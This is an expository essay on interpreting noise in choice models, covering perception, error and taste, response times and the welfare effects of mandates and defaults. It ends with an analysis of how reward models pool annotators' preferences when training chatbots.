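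The experimenters also scanned the brains of the 30 people who saw coins, and estimated from each scan how precisely the brain was representing the first amount. On trials where this signal was noisier, choices were less consistent and further from those of someone who maximises average winnings. The second effect was small. Measured by the chance of winning that would justify a person's choices, the average distance rose from 16.7 to 18.5 percentage points. These fluctuations happened without any change in the options or their order, and a model that treats every inconsistent choice as a new taste gives no reason to expect them to vary with how precisely the brain represents an amount.

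### Harder questions and less time

Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber (2023) made the chance of winning, rather than the prize, harder to grasp. They asked people what sure sum they would value as much as a gamble. People usually overvalue gambles with a small chance of winning and undervalue those with a large one, as though every probability were closer to one half than it is. Shrinkage towards a prior centred on one half would have this effect. Enke and Graeber described some gambles as lotteries over other lotteries, so people had to work out the overall chance themselves. According to Woodford, this increased both the bias and the noise.

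They also asked people how unsure they were of their own valuations, a measure they call "cognitive uncertainty". Woodford reproduces results from 700 people. Raising the chance of winning from 10% to 90% would raise the average valuation by about 52% of the prize among those who reported no uncertainty, but by only about 27% among those who reported the most. Someone who valued gambles at their average payoff would raise her valuation by 80% of the prize.

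A person's valuation has to lie between zero and the prize, which complicates the comparison. If she picks a number at random in that range, her answers average half the prize whatever the chance of winning. If three people in ten do this and the other seven answer correctly, average valuations will rise by only 56% of the prize instead of 80%, even though nobody has combined a signal with a prior. Random answers are late noise, so a shift in the average on a bounded scale is weaker evidence for early noise than a shift in the point where choices split evenly. Median valuations would help because a minority of random answers moves them much less.

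Time pressure should also make perception noisier, because people have less time to collect signals. Rafael Polanía, Christian Ruff and Woodford (2019) asked people to rate foods and found that hurrying them changed the average ratings. Woodford reports that the changes fit Bayesian inference from noisier evidence about each food's value. Most of the other experiments involve numbers, whereas here people had to judge a value they weren't shown. But researchers again don't know the true value. A hungry person in a hurry might attend to taste and forget about health, so the time limit could change what she was rating as well as how precisely she rated it.

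Experiments that give people a second mental task while they choose have had mixed results. In four studies that Khaw and colleagues cite, people who had to remember a string of letters or numbers took fewer risks. In a fifth, by Olschewski and colleagues in 2018, the extra task made choices more random, as late noise predicts, but increased caution only slightly, and the increase could have been chance. Khaw and colleagues object that the fifth study measured caution with an additive-noise model that fits their own data poorly. The objection is reasonable because the choice of noise model can change estimates of risk aversion, but a good test of the early-noise account shouldn't depend on assuming that its noise model is right.

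### When the range of numbers widens

The experiments so far make a particular option harder to perceive. People also perceive an option less precisely when the *other* options they meet are more varied. The usual explanation is that the brain has a limited number of distinguishable internal states and spreads them over the range of values it expects. If the range doubles, two given values are half as far apart on the internal scale, while the noise stays the same.

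Camillo Padoa-Schioppa observed this directly in 2009, in monkeys choosing between quantities of two juices. Certain cells fired faster when more juice was offered, but the same quantity produced a smaller response in sessions with a wider range of quantities. Woodford points out that the smaller response doesn't mean the monkeys valued the juice less, because they seem to have taken the range into account in reading the signal. They were less reliable at telling two drops from four in those sessions.

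Cary Frydman and Lawrence Jin (2022) found a similar effect in people. They repeated the experiment in which people say whether a two-digit number is above or below 65, but drew the numbers from a wide range in one condition and a narrow range in the other. For numbers close to 65, people in the wide condition were slower and still made more mistakes. In a second experiment, people chose between gambles and sure sums. Thirty of the choices were the same in both conditions, and on these people responded less consistently to differences in value when the other trials contained a wider range of payoffs.

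The number task supports early noise more strongly than the gambles do. Its questions have right answers that don't depend on taste, so taste can't explain the extra mistakes. For gambles, Khaw and colleagues show that under one version of this theory, ν grows in proportion to σ. The ratio ν²/σ² then stays the same, and so does the prize a person needs. A wider range should therefore make her choices more random without making her more cautious, but the same would happen if late noise grew with the range. To explain this pattern, a random-taste model would need her taste for a given gamble to become more changeable whenever she has seen a wider variety of other gambles.

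### What slow choices reveal

People took longest over numbers close to 65, which suggests that slow choices indicate small differences. An analyst can therefore use response times to learn something about the options that choice frequencies leave out.

A standard model treats a decision as a running total of evidence. The total drifts towards the better option at a rate δ, which is larger when the difference in value is larger, and it also fluctuates at random with variance s² per second. The person chooses an option when the total favours it by an amount b. For a fixed b, the model gives

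log-odds of choosing the better option = 2δb/s²

average time = (b/δ) × (share of better choices − share of worse choices)

Suppose two people each choose A over B 76% of the time, but one takes four times as long on average. If s is the same for both, the slower person's δ must be half the other's and her b twice as large. She sees less difference between the options and makes up for it by being more careful. Choice frequencies depend only on the product of δ and b, so we can't tell the two people apart from their choices alone.

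Drew Fudenberg, Philipp Strack and Tomasz Strzalecki (2018) asked how much evidence a person should wait for if delay makes her worse off and she doesn't know how far apart the options are in value. If neither option is clearly ahead after a while, they are probably close in value. More thought is then unlikely to gain her much, so she should settle for less evidence. In their model b falls over time, and the first formula still holds with the value of b at the moment she chooses. Slower choices are therefore less accurate, even for a single pair of options. For example, if she picks the better option 76% of the time when she chooses early, and b has halved by the time she chooses late, she picks it only 64% of the time when she chooses late.

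To check this prediction, an experimenter has to know which choices are mistakes. The psychologist Sean Duffy and the economist John Smith had people choose between two lines and paid them more the longer the line they chose, so everyone wanted the longer line and the experimenters could identify mistakes by measuring the lines. Mistakes became gradually rarer as the difference in length grew, and they took longer than correct choices. The Gumbel noise assumed in the Bradley-Terry model also fit the errors better than normal noise did. The familiar curve can therefore arise when tastes are fixed and known, though the experiment doesn't show whether people misperceived the lines or made errors in comparing them.

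Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer (2021) used response times to solve a problem that the café example raised earlier. There, 70% of customers chose juice over coffee, but coffee could still have the higher average utility if a minority loved it. Let V be how much more a customer values coffee than juice on a given occasion. Then

average of V = ∫ [P(V > z) − P(V < −z)] dz, over all z from 0 upwards

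If people choose faster when the difference V is larger in size, then for each z there is a moment by which everyone with V above z has ordered coffee and everyone with V below −z has ordered juice. If total juice orders exceed total coffee orders at every moment from the first order onwards, the expression in brackets is never positive, so juice has the higher average utility. This conclusion requires no assumption about the shape of the noise.

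In the original café, where each customer values her drinks at 3, 2 and 1, the quickest orders come from 60% of customers, with 50% choosing juice and 10% choosing coffee. Juice stays ahead through the final count of 70 to 30, so the analyst can conclude that it has the higher average. If instead the 20% of customers who rank coffee first value it at 10, the first 20% of orders are all for coffee, and juice overtakes it later. Because neither drink leads throughout, the analyst can't use the rule to tell which has the higher average, but the early coffee orders are a reason not to rely on the majority.

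The method works only if strength of preference affects speed in the same way for every customer. Otherwise, someone who reads the menu slowly will look indifferent. The method also measures the strength of whatever drives the choice, which is a belief on the noisy-perception reading. A shopper who relies on a brand's reputation may choose it quickly and almost every time, even though the other brand is just as good.

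### Confusion, complexity and taste

Ryan Oprea (2024) tried to remove risk altogether. In a lottery where 10 of 100 boxes contain $25 and the rest are empty, a person receives the contents of one box drawn at random. Oprea's "mirror" of that lottery pays the average of all the boxes, $2.50, for certain. Attitudes to risk should not affect what people would pay for the mirror. Yet people overvalued and undervalued mirrors in much the same pattern as lotteries, which suggests that the pattern comes from the difficulty of working out what something is worth.

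Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and colleagues replied that about three-quarters of the participants had got at least one comprehension question wrong. Those who made no mistakes typically valued the mirrors correctly. If the others mistook a mirror for a lottery, their answers show how people value lotteries and are not evidence about complexity. If they understood that the payment was certain but found the average hard to work out, Oprea's conclusion holds for them. We can't tell which happened from a wrong answer to a comprehension question. But the result for people who understood the task makes it harder to claim that the usual attitudes to lotteries come only from trouble with arithmetic.

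Measures of cognitive uncertainty have a similar weakness. A person may report being unsure because she perceives the chance of winning imprecisely, because she has misunderstood the question, or because she doesn't know how much risk she wants to take. Only the first is the noise in the Bayesian model. A more complicated description of the gamble also makes misunderstanding more likely.

Some of the variation also remains when the measured noise is low. Enke and Graeber's respondents who reported no uncertainty still raised their valuations by only 52% of the prize when the average payoff rose by 80% of it. They may have been overconfident, or their valuations may reflect their preferences. De Hollander and colleagues explain why some people like gambling by giving them optimistic priors about the prizes. These priors are fitted to the same choices they explain, so at any one level of noise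 they could actually reflect a taste for gambling. Varying the noise makes the two easier to tell apart, because a prior matters more when perception is poor, while the effect of a taste need not change.

Mosteller and Nogee offered participants bets against particular hands of dice. One participant seldom played against a certain hand, whatever the terms, although he accepted the same or worse terms against a hand that was harder to beat. In the passage that Woodford reproduces, he explained afterwards that he knew he was doing this. He felt that the hand was unlucky for him, and he "just didn't like it". The first reason sounds like a mistaken belief and the second like a taste, so his choices are hard to classify even with his own explanation.

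## How the reading changes judgements of welfare

Whether anyone should have talked that gambler out of avoiding the unlucky hand depends on whether the avoidance came from a belief or a taste. A planner who uses a fitted choice model to decide what to offer people faces the same problem, because different readings of the model's noise lead to opposite recommendations.

### What free choice is worth

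Suppose Thurstone's model fits people's choices with v(A) = 1, v(B) = 0 and independent normal shocks ε with a standard deviation of 1. As before, 76% choose A. A planner can let people choose or give everyone A.

If the shocks are tastes, they count towards welfare and everyone picks what is best for her. Average welfare is then the expected maximum utility, the measure of consumer surplus associated with McFadden:

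E[max(v(A) + ε(A), v(B) + ε(B))]

If the shocks are errors, they change what people pick but not what it is worth to them. Average welfare is then each option's v multiplied by its choice frequency:

v(A) · P(A) + v(B) · P(B)

The second formula gives 0.76. With normal shocks, the first is larger by σ√2 · φ((v(A) − v(B)) / (σ√2)), where φ is the standard normal density. The difference is 1.41 × 0.31, or 0.44, so free choice is worth 1.20 on the taste reading. Giving everyone A is worth 1.00 on both readings, because the shocks to A average zero across the whole population. Compared with free choice, imposing A therefore lowers welfare by 0.20 if the noise is taste and raises it by 0.24 if the noise is error.

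The loss of 0.20 falls entirely on the 24% who want B, who prefer it by 0.83 on average. This estimate of the loss relies on the assumed bell curve, but an analyst could check it by putting a toll on B and observing how many people still choose it. The model predicts that 24% choose B with no toll, 14% at a toll worth 0.5, 8% at 1, and 2% at 2. Each small rise in the toll costs those who still choose B the amount of the rise and costs everyone else nothing. Adding up these costs until nobody chooses B gives the value of having B available, which is again 0.20 under the model's predictions. Similarly, *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models* (2020) recovers average surplus without first working out the distribution of the shocks, provided the analyst interprets them as tastes.

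People's responses to the toll cannot show whether that interpretation is correct. If the people choosing B are making slips, they may respond to the toll just as people who prefer B would, and the analyst will put a value of 0.20 on an option that people would be 0.24 better off without. *Identifying the Distribution of Welfare from Discrete Choice* (2023), which allows tastes to differ in any way, concedes that errors may explain much of the variation in choices and could bias its welfare estimates.

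### More options, fewer options or clearer ones

On the noisy-perception reading, suppose A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, but the chooser initially expects the same of both. Free choice is then worth 0.76, the same as with errors, although here she chooses as well as her poor information allows. The table adds two more policies. One offers a third option, C, with v = 0 and its own shock. The other makes the options clearer, which halves any noise in perception.

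| Policy | Noise is taste | Noise is late error | Noise is in perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice between A and B | 1.20 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Everyone gets A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Free choice with C added | 1.33 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Free choice with clearer options | 1.20 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

If tastes vary, adding C helps because some people will like it best. If choices vary because of error, adding C gives people another chance to choose something worse than A. A Bayesian would still gain from a third option on average across the menus she expects to meet, but C hurts her here because it is worse than A. Making the options clearer helps only when the noise is in perception. Perfect clarity would then raise welfare to 1.00, so better information can add up to 0.24, as much as imposing A. For errors made after perception, a chance to check or undo the choice would be more useful than a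 better label.

A mandate does as well as perfect information in this example only because A is better for everyone. In the earlier coffee example, lattes suited 82.5% of people and each person had a 90% chance of judging correctly which drink suited her, so 76% ordered lattes. If a suitable drink has a value of 1 and an unsuitable one 0, the average value is 0.90 when people choose for themselves and 0.825 when everyone gets a latte. If the two percentages are swapped, 76% still order lattes, but the average value is 0.825 when people choose for themselves and 0.90 when everyone gets a latte.

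In the swapped case, as with the two bags of coffee, people would do better to ignore their noisy impressions and rely on the odds. The planner could get the same 0.90 by telling people that lattes suit 90% of them, and anyone with better evidence about her own digestion could still use that evidence.

*The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (Manski and Sheshinski, 2023) applies the same reasoning to medical guidelines. A doctor often knows things about a patient that the guideline panel does not. If doctors judge the probabilities correctly, a mandate can never do better than leaving the choice to them. The advantage of free choice is the share of patients for whom the treatment that isn't mandated is better, multiplied by their average gain from it.

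Doctors who misjudge the probabilities may do worse than the guideline, but the size of their errors is a poor measure of the harm. Suppose treatment is worthwhile when the risk of illness is above 20%. A doctor who thinks a 30% risk is 90% is still right to treat the patient, while one who thinks a 25% risk is 15% wrongly withholds treatment, even though her estimate is much closer. A survey showing that people hold inaccurate beliefs is therefore not enough to justify overruling their choices.

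### Why people stay with a default

A default is milder than a mandate because people can opt out. *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) describes people as behaving as if opting out had a cost. Part of this cost may be real, such as time and mental effort, and the rest may reflect a mistake, such as never noticing that there is a choice.

Suppose a worker's best pension contribution is worth $500 more to her than the default, but she behaves as if opting out would cost her $2,000, so she stays. Making her choose would leave her $500 better off if none of that cost is real and $1,500 worse off if all of it is. She would break even if a quarter of it is real.

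Goldin and Reck used employees' pension contributions to estimate the break-even point for a whole firm, which was only 8% of the apparent cost of opting out, or about $160 for the median employee. If the real share of the cost is smaller than that, the firm should get employees to choose for themselves; if it is larger, the firm should set the default that the fewest would opt out of. An earlier study by Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov had found that the best default was much the same whatever the explanation for inertia. Goldin and Reck reply that this holds mainly when the firm has no way to make people choose.

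They find it hard to imagine a convincing test of how much of the cost is real. *Rationalizations and Mistakes* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) describes the same ambiguity outside pensions, when people keep an old health insurance plan or fail to claim a benefit.

### Who may call a choice a mistake

Economists disagree about what evidence would justify overruling a choice. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to avoid asking what people truly want. They define welfare by choice, so that A is better than B for a person only if she never chooses B when A is available. This rule never overrules a choice and never ranks options in a cycle. But it does not rank A and B for someone who chooses A 76% of the time. In Thurstone's model every option has some chance of being chosen, so the rule ranks nothing if the analyst applies it to all of a person's choices.

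The analyst therefore has to sort the choices first. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger and passing moods, but not the way the options are presented, as circumstances that matter for welfare, so B can be better for someone when she is hungry and A better when she is not. They would also discard choices that a person made while misunderstanding the options. They accept as evidence her own report that she overlooked something, a test showing that she didn't know a key fact, and findings from psychology and neuroscience about failures of attention or memory. One of their examples is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. These visitors know which way the traffic comes and would choose differently if they were paying attention.

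Bernheim and Rangel's test suits some kinds of noise better than others. They define the options by the information objectively available to the chooser. A shopper who misreads a legible label has misunderstood her options, so the analyst can discard her choice. If the label was illegible and she made a sensible guess, her choice still counts, even though she would have chosen differently with a better label. An occasional slip in comparing two well-understood options may leave no evidence of the mistake.

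They also see problems with going by whichever option a person chooses more often, as fitted scores do. She may have made her rarer choices when she had the clearest information, and the count depends on which situations the analyst includes. Asking her which choices she stands by doesn't solve this, because her answer is another choice made at a particular time and in a particular setting, and she might answer differently in another.

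Other economists would use more evidence. As Bernheim and Rangel report, Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argue that choices alone cannot identify preferences. An analyst can sometimes keep a mistaken choice as evidence by reinterpreting it as a choice from the menu the person thought she faced, but this requires a theory of what she got wrong. Kahneman and colleagues proposed measuring how good people's experiences are. By that measure, a disappointing meal could count against the decision to order it. Bernheim objects that inferring well-being from choices and measuring it directly both raise serious conceptual difficulties. Robert Sugden, by contrast, values people's opportunity to choose whether or not their preferences are coherent, so he does not need to identify their mistakes.

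Evidence of misunderstanding is strongest when we can check the person's belief against something, such as a label or the direction of the traffic. Such evidence can justify correcting particular choices, but not treating all the remaining variation as error.

### When tastes and errors are mixed

In practice, some of the noise is probably taste and some error. Suppose a share q of each shock's variance is taste and the rest is error, with both parts normal and independent. The taste part of a shock of size ε is then qε on average, by the same arithmetic that shrinks a noisy signal towards the prior. In the running example, the average value of free choice is therefore

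0.76 + 0.44q

Free choice is better than giving everyone A if q is above about 55%. The choice frequencies are 76% and 24% whatever q is, so the planner can't tell from them whether q is above that threshold.

With more than two options, the planner can also offer a shorter menu, and the best menu can change as people become more accurate. Manski and Sheshinski give an example with three people who live at −0.5, 1 and 2 along a road, and three possible shops at 0.5, 1 and 1.6. Each person's loss is the squared distance to the shop she uses. Everyone makes the errors assumed in the Bradley-Terry model, with precision λ. The table gives the average loss for these locations, and the best policy in each row is in bold.

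| Precision, λ | Middle shop only | Two outer shops | All three shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **1.08** | 1.27 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 1.08 | **0.60** | 0.70 |
| 5 | 1.08 | 0.48 | **0.42** |

When choices are nearly random, the planner should open only the middle shop, which is never very far from anyone. At moderate precision, the planner should close only the middle shop, because the two people at the ends sometimes go there by mistake, while the person who lives next to it loses little by going elsewhere. When people rarely make mistakes, all three shops should open. A planner who knew everyone's tastes but misjudged their precision could therefore close the wrong shop.

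Knowing how well each mandate would work may not be enough to tell whether a mandate is better than free choice either. If treatment A works for 60% of patients and B for 30%, giving everyone A helps 60%. Given only those two figures, Manski and Sheshinski's bounds on the share of patients helped by free choice run from 0% to 90%. If the treatments work for different people, free choice helps 90% when everyone picks correctly and none when everyone who could benefit picks the wrong treatment.

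They recommend that economists treat this as a decision under uncertainty instead of assuming a convenient split. In the running example, imposing A risks a loss of 0.20 and leaving people alone risks forgoing 0.24, so neither is clearly safer. Making the options clearer does no harm on any of the three readings, apart from the cost of providing the information and the time people spend on it. But it doesn't help if the noise is late error, and a planner who can't rule that out may still have to decide whether to restrict the menu.

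## Reward models when annotators want different things

A developer who trains a chatbot on preference labels is in much the same position as that planner. Many people supply the labels, training turns the labels into one score per response, and that score shapes the answer for everyone who sends the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss treats the labels as though they all came from one person with fixed utilities and logistic noise. If the labels vary because people want different things, the score may not measure how good a response is for people on average.

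### Sixty against forty

Suppose 60% of annotators get 2 more units of utility from response A than from response B, while the other 40% get 4 fewer units from A than from B. They all choose with the same logistic noise.

| Population | Gain from A over B | Share of labels for A |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (60%) | +2 | 88% |
| Minority (40%) | −4 | 2% |
| Both groups together | −0.4 on average | 53.6% |
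| Identical people | +0.14 each | 53.6% |

Annotators prefer A in 53.6% of the labels, so the reward model scores it 0.14 higher, the log-odds of 53.6%. But giving everyone A instead of B would lower average utility by 0.4 (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4). A population of identical people who each gain 0.14 from A would produce the same labels. The developer can't tell which population she has from labels on this pair, however many she collects, yet B is the better single answer for the divided population and A is better for the identical one.

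The score goes wrong because the logistic curve flattens. A member of the minority already chooses B 98% of the time, so if she lost 40 units from A instead of 4, A's share of the labels would fall by less than one percentage point, while the average loss would rise from 0.4 to 14.8.

Noisier annotators would give a better answer here. With ten times as much noise, A would win only 49.0% of the labels and B would get the higher score. More noise moves each person's choice toward the middle of the curve, where it is almost straight. Her chance of choosing A then changes roughly in proportion to what she gains or loses, so A's share of the labels follows average utility. With no noise, the labels would reflect only how many people prefer each option, and A would win 60 to 40.

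Training the language model can then magnify a small lead. Developers usually maximise the score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best solution multiplies each response's original probability by e^(score/k), where k is the penalty's weight. If the original model produces A and B equally often and k is 0.1, the trained model will produce A 81% of the time.

### Pooled scores follow the Borda count

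When there are more than two responses, pooling annotators' preferences is in effect holding an election. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that training on pooled comparisons ranks responses by their *Borda count*, a long-established voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of winning against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score.

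The result follows from how the loss works. At its minimum, no small change to a response's score can reduce the loss further, which requires the response's predicted wins to equal its actual wins:

sum over b of 1 / (1 + e^−(sa − sb)) = sum over b of P(a over b)

Both sums run over all responses and count a response's comparison with itself as half a win. The left side rises with a's score, so a response that wins more often must have a higher score.

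*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that Borda can fail to pick an option that beats every other head-to-head. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so it wins 60% of its comparisons. B loses to A but always beats C, so it wins 70% of its comparisons and gets the highest Borda score. This isn't clearly a mistake, since A is the last choice of 40% of people and B is nobody's last choice.

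Borda count can also rank responses differently from average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from well-off families. Most of them would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. The few who need the grant lose far more than the others gain. When each annotator's choices follow her own utilities without error, her contribution to a response's Borda count depends only on where she ranks it. A student who can't afford college without the grant therefore has no more influence than one who finds the information mildly useful and ranks it equally high.

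The ranking also depends on which responses the developer compares. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025), two equally sized groups judge three responses. One group values them at 6, 1 and 4, the other at 3, 9 and 4, so the second response has the highest average. It also gets the highest score if the third response makes up 2% of those drawn for comparison. At 4%, the first response scores highest, because it beats the third more often than the second does (57% of the time, against 52%). The ranking changes even though both groups' values stay the same, and the problem remains with unlimited data.

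To see how often this could matter, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and estimated how much each group of respondents valued each answer. Changing how often each answer came up for comparison could change the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions, and the top answer for 136. These figures depend on a formula that converts an answer's popularity into a utility, so they show that real disagreements can be of the kind that causes the problem, but not how often it occurs in actual reward models.

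### How much average utility the labels can lose

Shirali and colleagues prove that when there are at least two responses and two types of annotator, no method can always recover even the ranking of responses by average utility from anonymous labels. Their proof covers any continuous curve relating utility differences to choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues had proved a similar result for annotators who always choose the response they prefer.

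An impossibility result doesn't say how much people stand to lose. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by *distortion*, which is the highest average utility anyone could achieve knowing everyone's tastes, divided by the average utility that a training method achieves. They take the worst case over all possible populations. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each person's log-odds of choosing A over B are β(uA − uB), so a larger β means less noise. If each person gives one label and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

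(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

In the worst case, the average utility people could have had is about 1.08 times what they get when β is 1, 2.5 times when β is 5, and 5 times when β is 10. At a β of 5, then, people may get only two-fifths of the average utility they could have had, even though someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

Gölz and colleagues prove the bound with a population that makes every comparison a tie. Suppose β is 5 and just under 20% of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. The rest value the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The special response then wins half its comparisons, like every other response. Its average utility is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others, but the labels don't distinguish it from them. A method therefore has to guess, and when there are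 many responses it will almost always miss the special one.

One method, *Nash learning from human feedback*, achieves the lowest possible distortion. It looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average in head-to-head comparisons, rather than giving each response a score. When β is large, the distortion of pooled reward models can be at least about β, roughly twice the minimum. With the usual limit on how far the language model may move from its original behaviour, their distortion can grow exponentially with β.

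The exponential case requires an awkward set of comparisons. Suppose a large majority loves response c, mildly likes a, and gets nothing from b, while a tiny minority wants only b. Annotators see a and b almost entirely in comparisons with c, and both nearly always lose. The minority's votes can give b slightly more wins against c than a gets, so b scores higher than a. If the original model hardly ever produces c, the limit on how far training can change the model keeps c rare. That leaves a and b, and training favors b, which almost nobody wants.

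These are worst cases with artificial populations. The exponential result also holds only when annotators compare responses that differ greatly from those the original model usually produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad pooled reward models can be when the two sets of responses match.

### Strong feelings and steady judgement look alike

The models so far give everyone the same amount of noise. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) lets the noise vary from prompt to prompt. Its model divides the gap between two responses' rewards by q, the size of the noise for that prompt, before applying the logistic curve. As in Thurstone's model, labels identify the gap only in units of the noise, but here the unit differs between prompts. A score gap of 1 on a question about medicine and a gap of 1 on a request for a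 limerick may therefore represent very different gaps in value, but the language model's training treats them as equal.

Noise can also differ between people, and then it affects how much each person's tastes count. Suppose half of the annotators gain 1 from A and the other half lose 1, so A and B are equally good on average. The first half judge carefully, with q at 0.5, and the second half hurry, with q at 2. A wins 88% of the labels from the careful half and 38% from the hurried half, or 63% overall. If everyone's q were 1, and the first half gained 2 from A while the second half lost only 0.5, A would win the same shares of labels but would be better by 0.75 on average. Even a developer who knew everyone's choice probabilities exactly would have to assume something about how one person's noise compares with another's to calculate average utility. The theorems about distortion make this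 assumption by giving everyone the same β.

Annotators' ratings of *how much* better a response is could help separate reward from noise. Khorasani and colleagues convert such ratings into margins in fixed reward units, then work out when the margins would determine q. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, each with a margin of 1, and the model's score for each comparison is

(reward gap − margin) / q

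The reward gap between a and c is the sum of the other two gaps, so adding the first two scores and subtracting the third cancels the rewards and leaves −1/q. If the margin between a and c were 2, the margins would cancel as well and q would remain unknown. One comparison per prompt is never enough to determine q, and most prompts in the data that Khorasani and colleagues use have only one. Their practical method therefore estimates q from features of the prompt, and they don't claim that this estimate equals the annotators' noise.

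With an 8-billion-parameter language model, the length-corrected version of the method beat the standard one in 68% of comparisons on one set of prompts and 65% on a second. Another reward model judged the responses, so these results are better evidence that the method raises scores than that it measures strength of feeling.

### Ways to handle mixed preferences

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each response a distribution of scores instead of a single number. One version uses Case III of Thurstone's law, which lets dispersions differ, and a neural network predicts each response's scale value and dispersion. Developers can treat a wide distribution as a sign that something missing from the data affects the labels. This version doesn't solve the 60/40 problem, though, because under Case III a response that wins more than half the labels on a pair must have the higher mean. A second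 version allows distributions of any shape over a fixed set of score values. It can represent a minority with strong feelings, but the 53.6% isn't enough to determine whether there is one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on comparisons in which half the labels marked the more helpful response and half marked the less harmful one. The reward models had no information about which question an annotator had answered. The more flexible version attributed 59% of the variation in utility to missing information when trained on the mixture, against 37% and 47% when trained on each half separately. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary pooled model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. The flexible version did so 32% of the time when responses were ranked by their average scores, but only 13% when they were ranked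 by the lowest 1% of each distribution. So the improvement came from a cautious rule for using the distributions, which gives extra weight to whoever dislikes a response most. That is sensible for harmful answers but may not be for disagreements about style. The annotators in this test also differed in the instructions they were given, not in what they wanted.

Another remedy is to record which labels come from the same person. Two labels from each annotator on the same pair show how much people's probabilities of choosing A differ, and Shirali and colleagues use this to correct the pooled score. Their correction is approximate and works best when disagreement is mild. In the 60/40 example, even if it started from the right average, it would put the variance of people's gains at 3.1, while the true variance is 8.6.

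If every type of annotator labels every pair, an exact method exists. It uses only the pairs on which all of them agree. Take panels of five, with three people from the majority and two from the minority. The odds that all five choose A, as against all five choosing B, are

e^(2 + 2 + 2 − 4 − 4) = e^−2

Unanimous panels therefore choose B 88% of the time. Dividing the log-odds of 2 by the five members gives 0.4, which is exactly B's average advantage. But fewer than two panels in a thousand would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that when there are more than three types, any loss that trains the language model directly and reaches the right answer with enough data must discard every panel whose members disagree. The developer can avoid this waste by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, but she then has to know each annotator's type and pay for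 the extra models.

Sometimes the developer doesn't have to choose one answer for everyone. If she could recognise the two groups in the 60/40 example, she could give each its preferred response, and average utility would be 1.2 higher than if everyone got B. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to groups that may overlap, such as older people and coffee experts. The method needs only one comparison per person, provided the developer knows which groups each user belongs to, both in training and in use. It gives every group the best worst-case guarantee that Gölz and colleagues found for the whole population. If the members of a group share a favourite response, the distortion for that group approaches 1.

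Brodkey and colleagues tried the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They generated one comparison per person from the ratings and measured utility with the ratings of people held out from training. For the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning for the whole population. Serving a coffee at random gave 1.12, so learning one policy for everybody left the worst-served group worse off than random choice. The worst-case guarantee can improve only if group membership predicts what people want, and disagreement *within* a group raises the original problem again. Personalised answers are also less suitable for questions of fact or safety than for choosing a coffee.

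Annotators could also rank three or more responses at once. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of training methods, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) attribute to Qin and colleagues the result that pairwise labels cannot identify hidden types of annotator and that longer rankings are necessary. A ranking of three contains three linked comparisons from one person, so it shows which tastes go together, as a second question to each customer did in the two cafés. But a ranking still gives only an order, so to infer how strongly people feel, the developer has to assume that the noise has a particular form and is equally large for everyone. To sort annotators into types, she would usually also assume that there are only a few types.

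### When pooling is good enough

Pooling is harmless for some kinds of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooled scores rank responses by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each one. Under this condition, people's gains from A over B are spread symmetrically around the average gain, so the majority favours the response that is better on average. The 60/40 example breaks this condition because the smaller group feels more strongly. Pooling also gets the order right whenever everyone agrees on it, even if some people care much more than others. As we saw with the noisier annotators, pooling comes close to ranking by average utility when differences in value are small compared with the noise.

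A developer might reasonably want the responses that most people prefer instead of those with the highest average utility. In the 60/40 example, that makes A the better choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and Borda limits their influence. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of how to combine people's interests a social and policy question.

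Even when average utility is the goal, the practical loss from pooling annotators may be modest. Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. An ordinary pooled reward model agreed with the annotators' average utility on 89.6% of test pairs, and training on unanimous labels raised agreement to 93.9%. However, length preferences are a simple case, and the simulation didn't include a small group with a great deal at stake.

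The strongest case for pooling treats the score as a prediction. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts from the probability that one response beats another in the data, without assuming that anyone has a utility. It proves that Bradley-Terry training finds the scores whose predictions come closest to those probabilities, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. With enough data and a flexible enough model, training will find scores that fit the probabilities exactly, if such scores exist. In the 60/40 example, a score gap of 0.14 correctly predicts that A will win 53.6% of new labels from the same population. Such predictions are enough for a developer who wants to know which of two chatbots people will choose more often.

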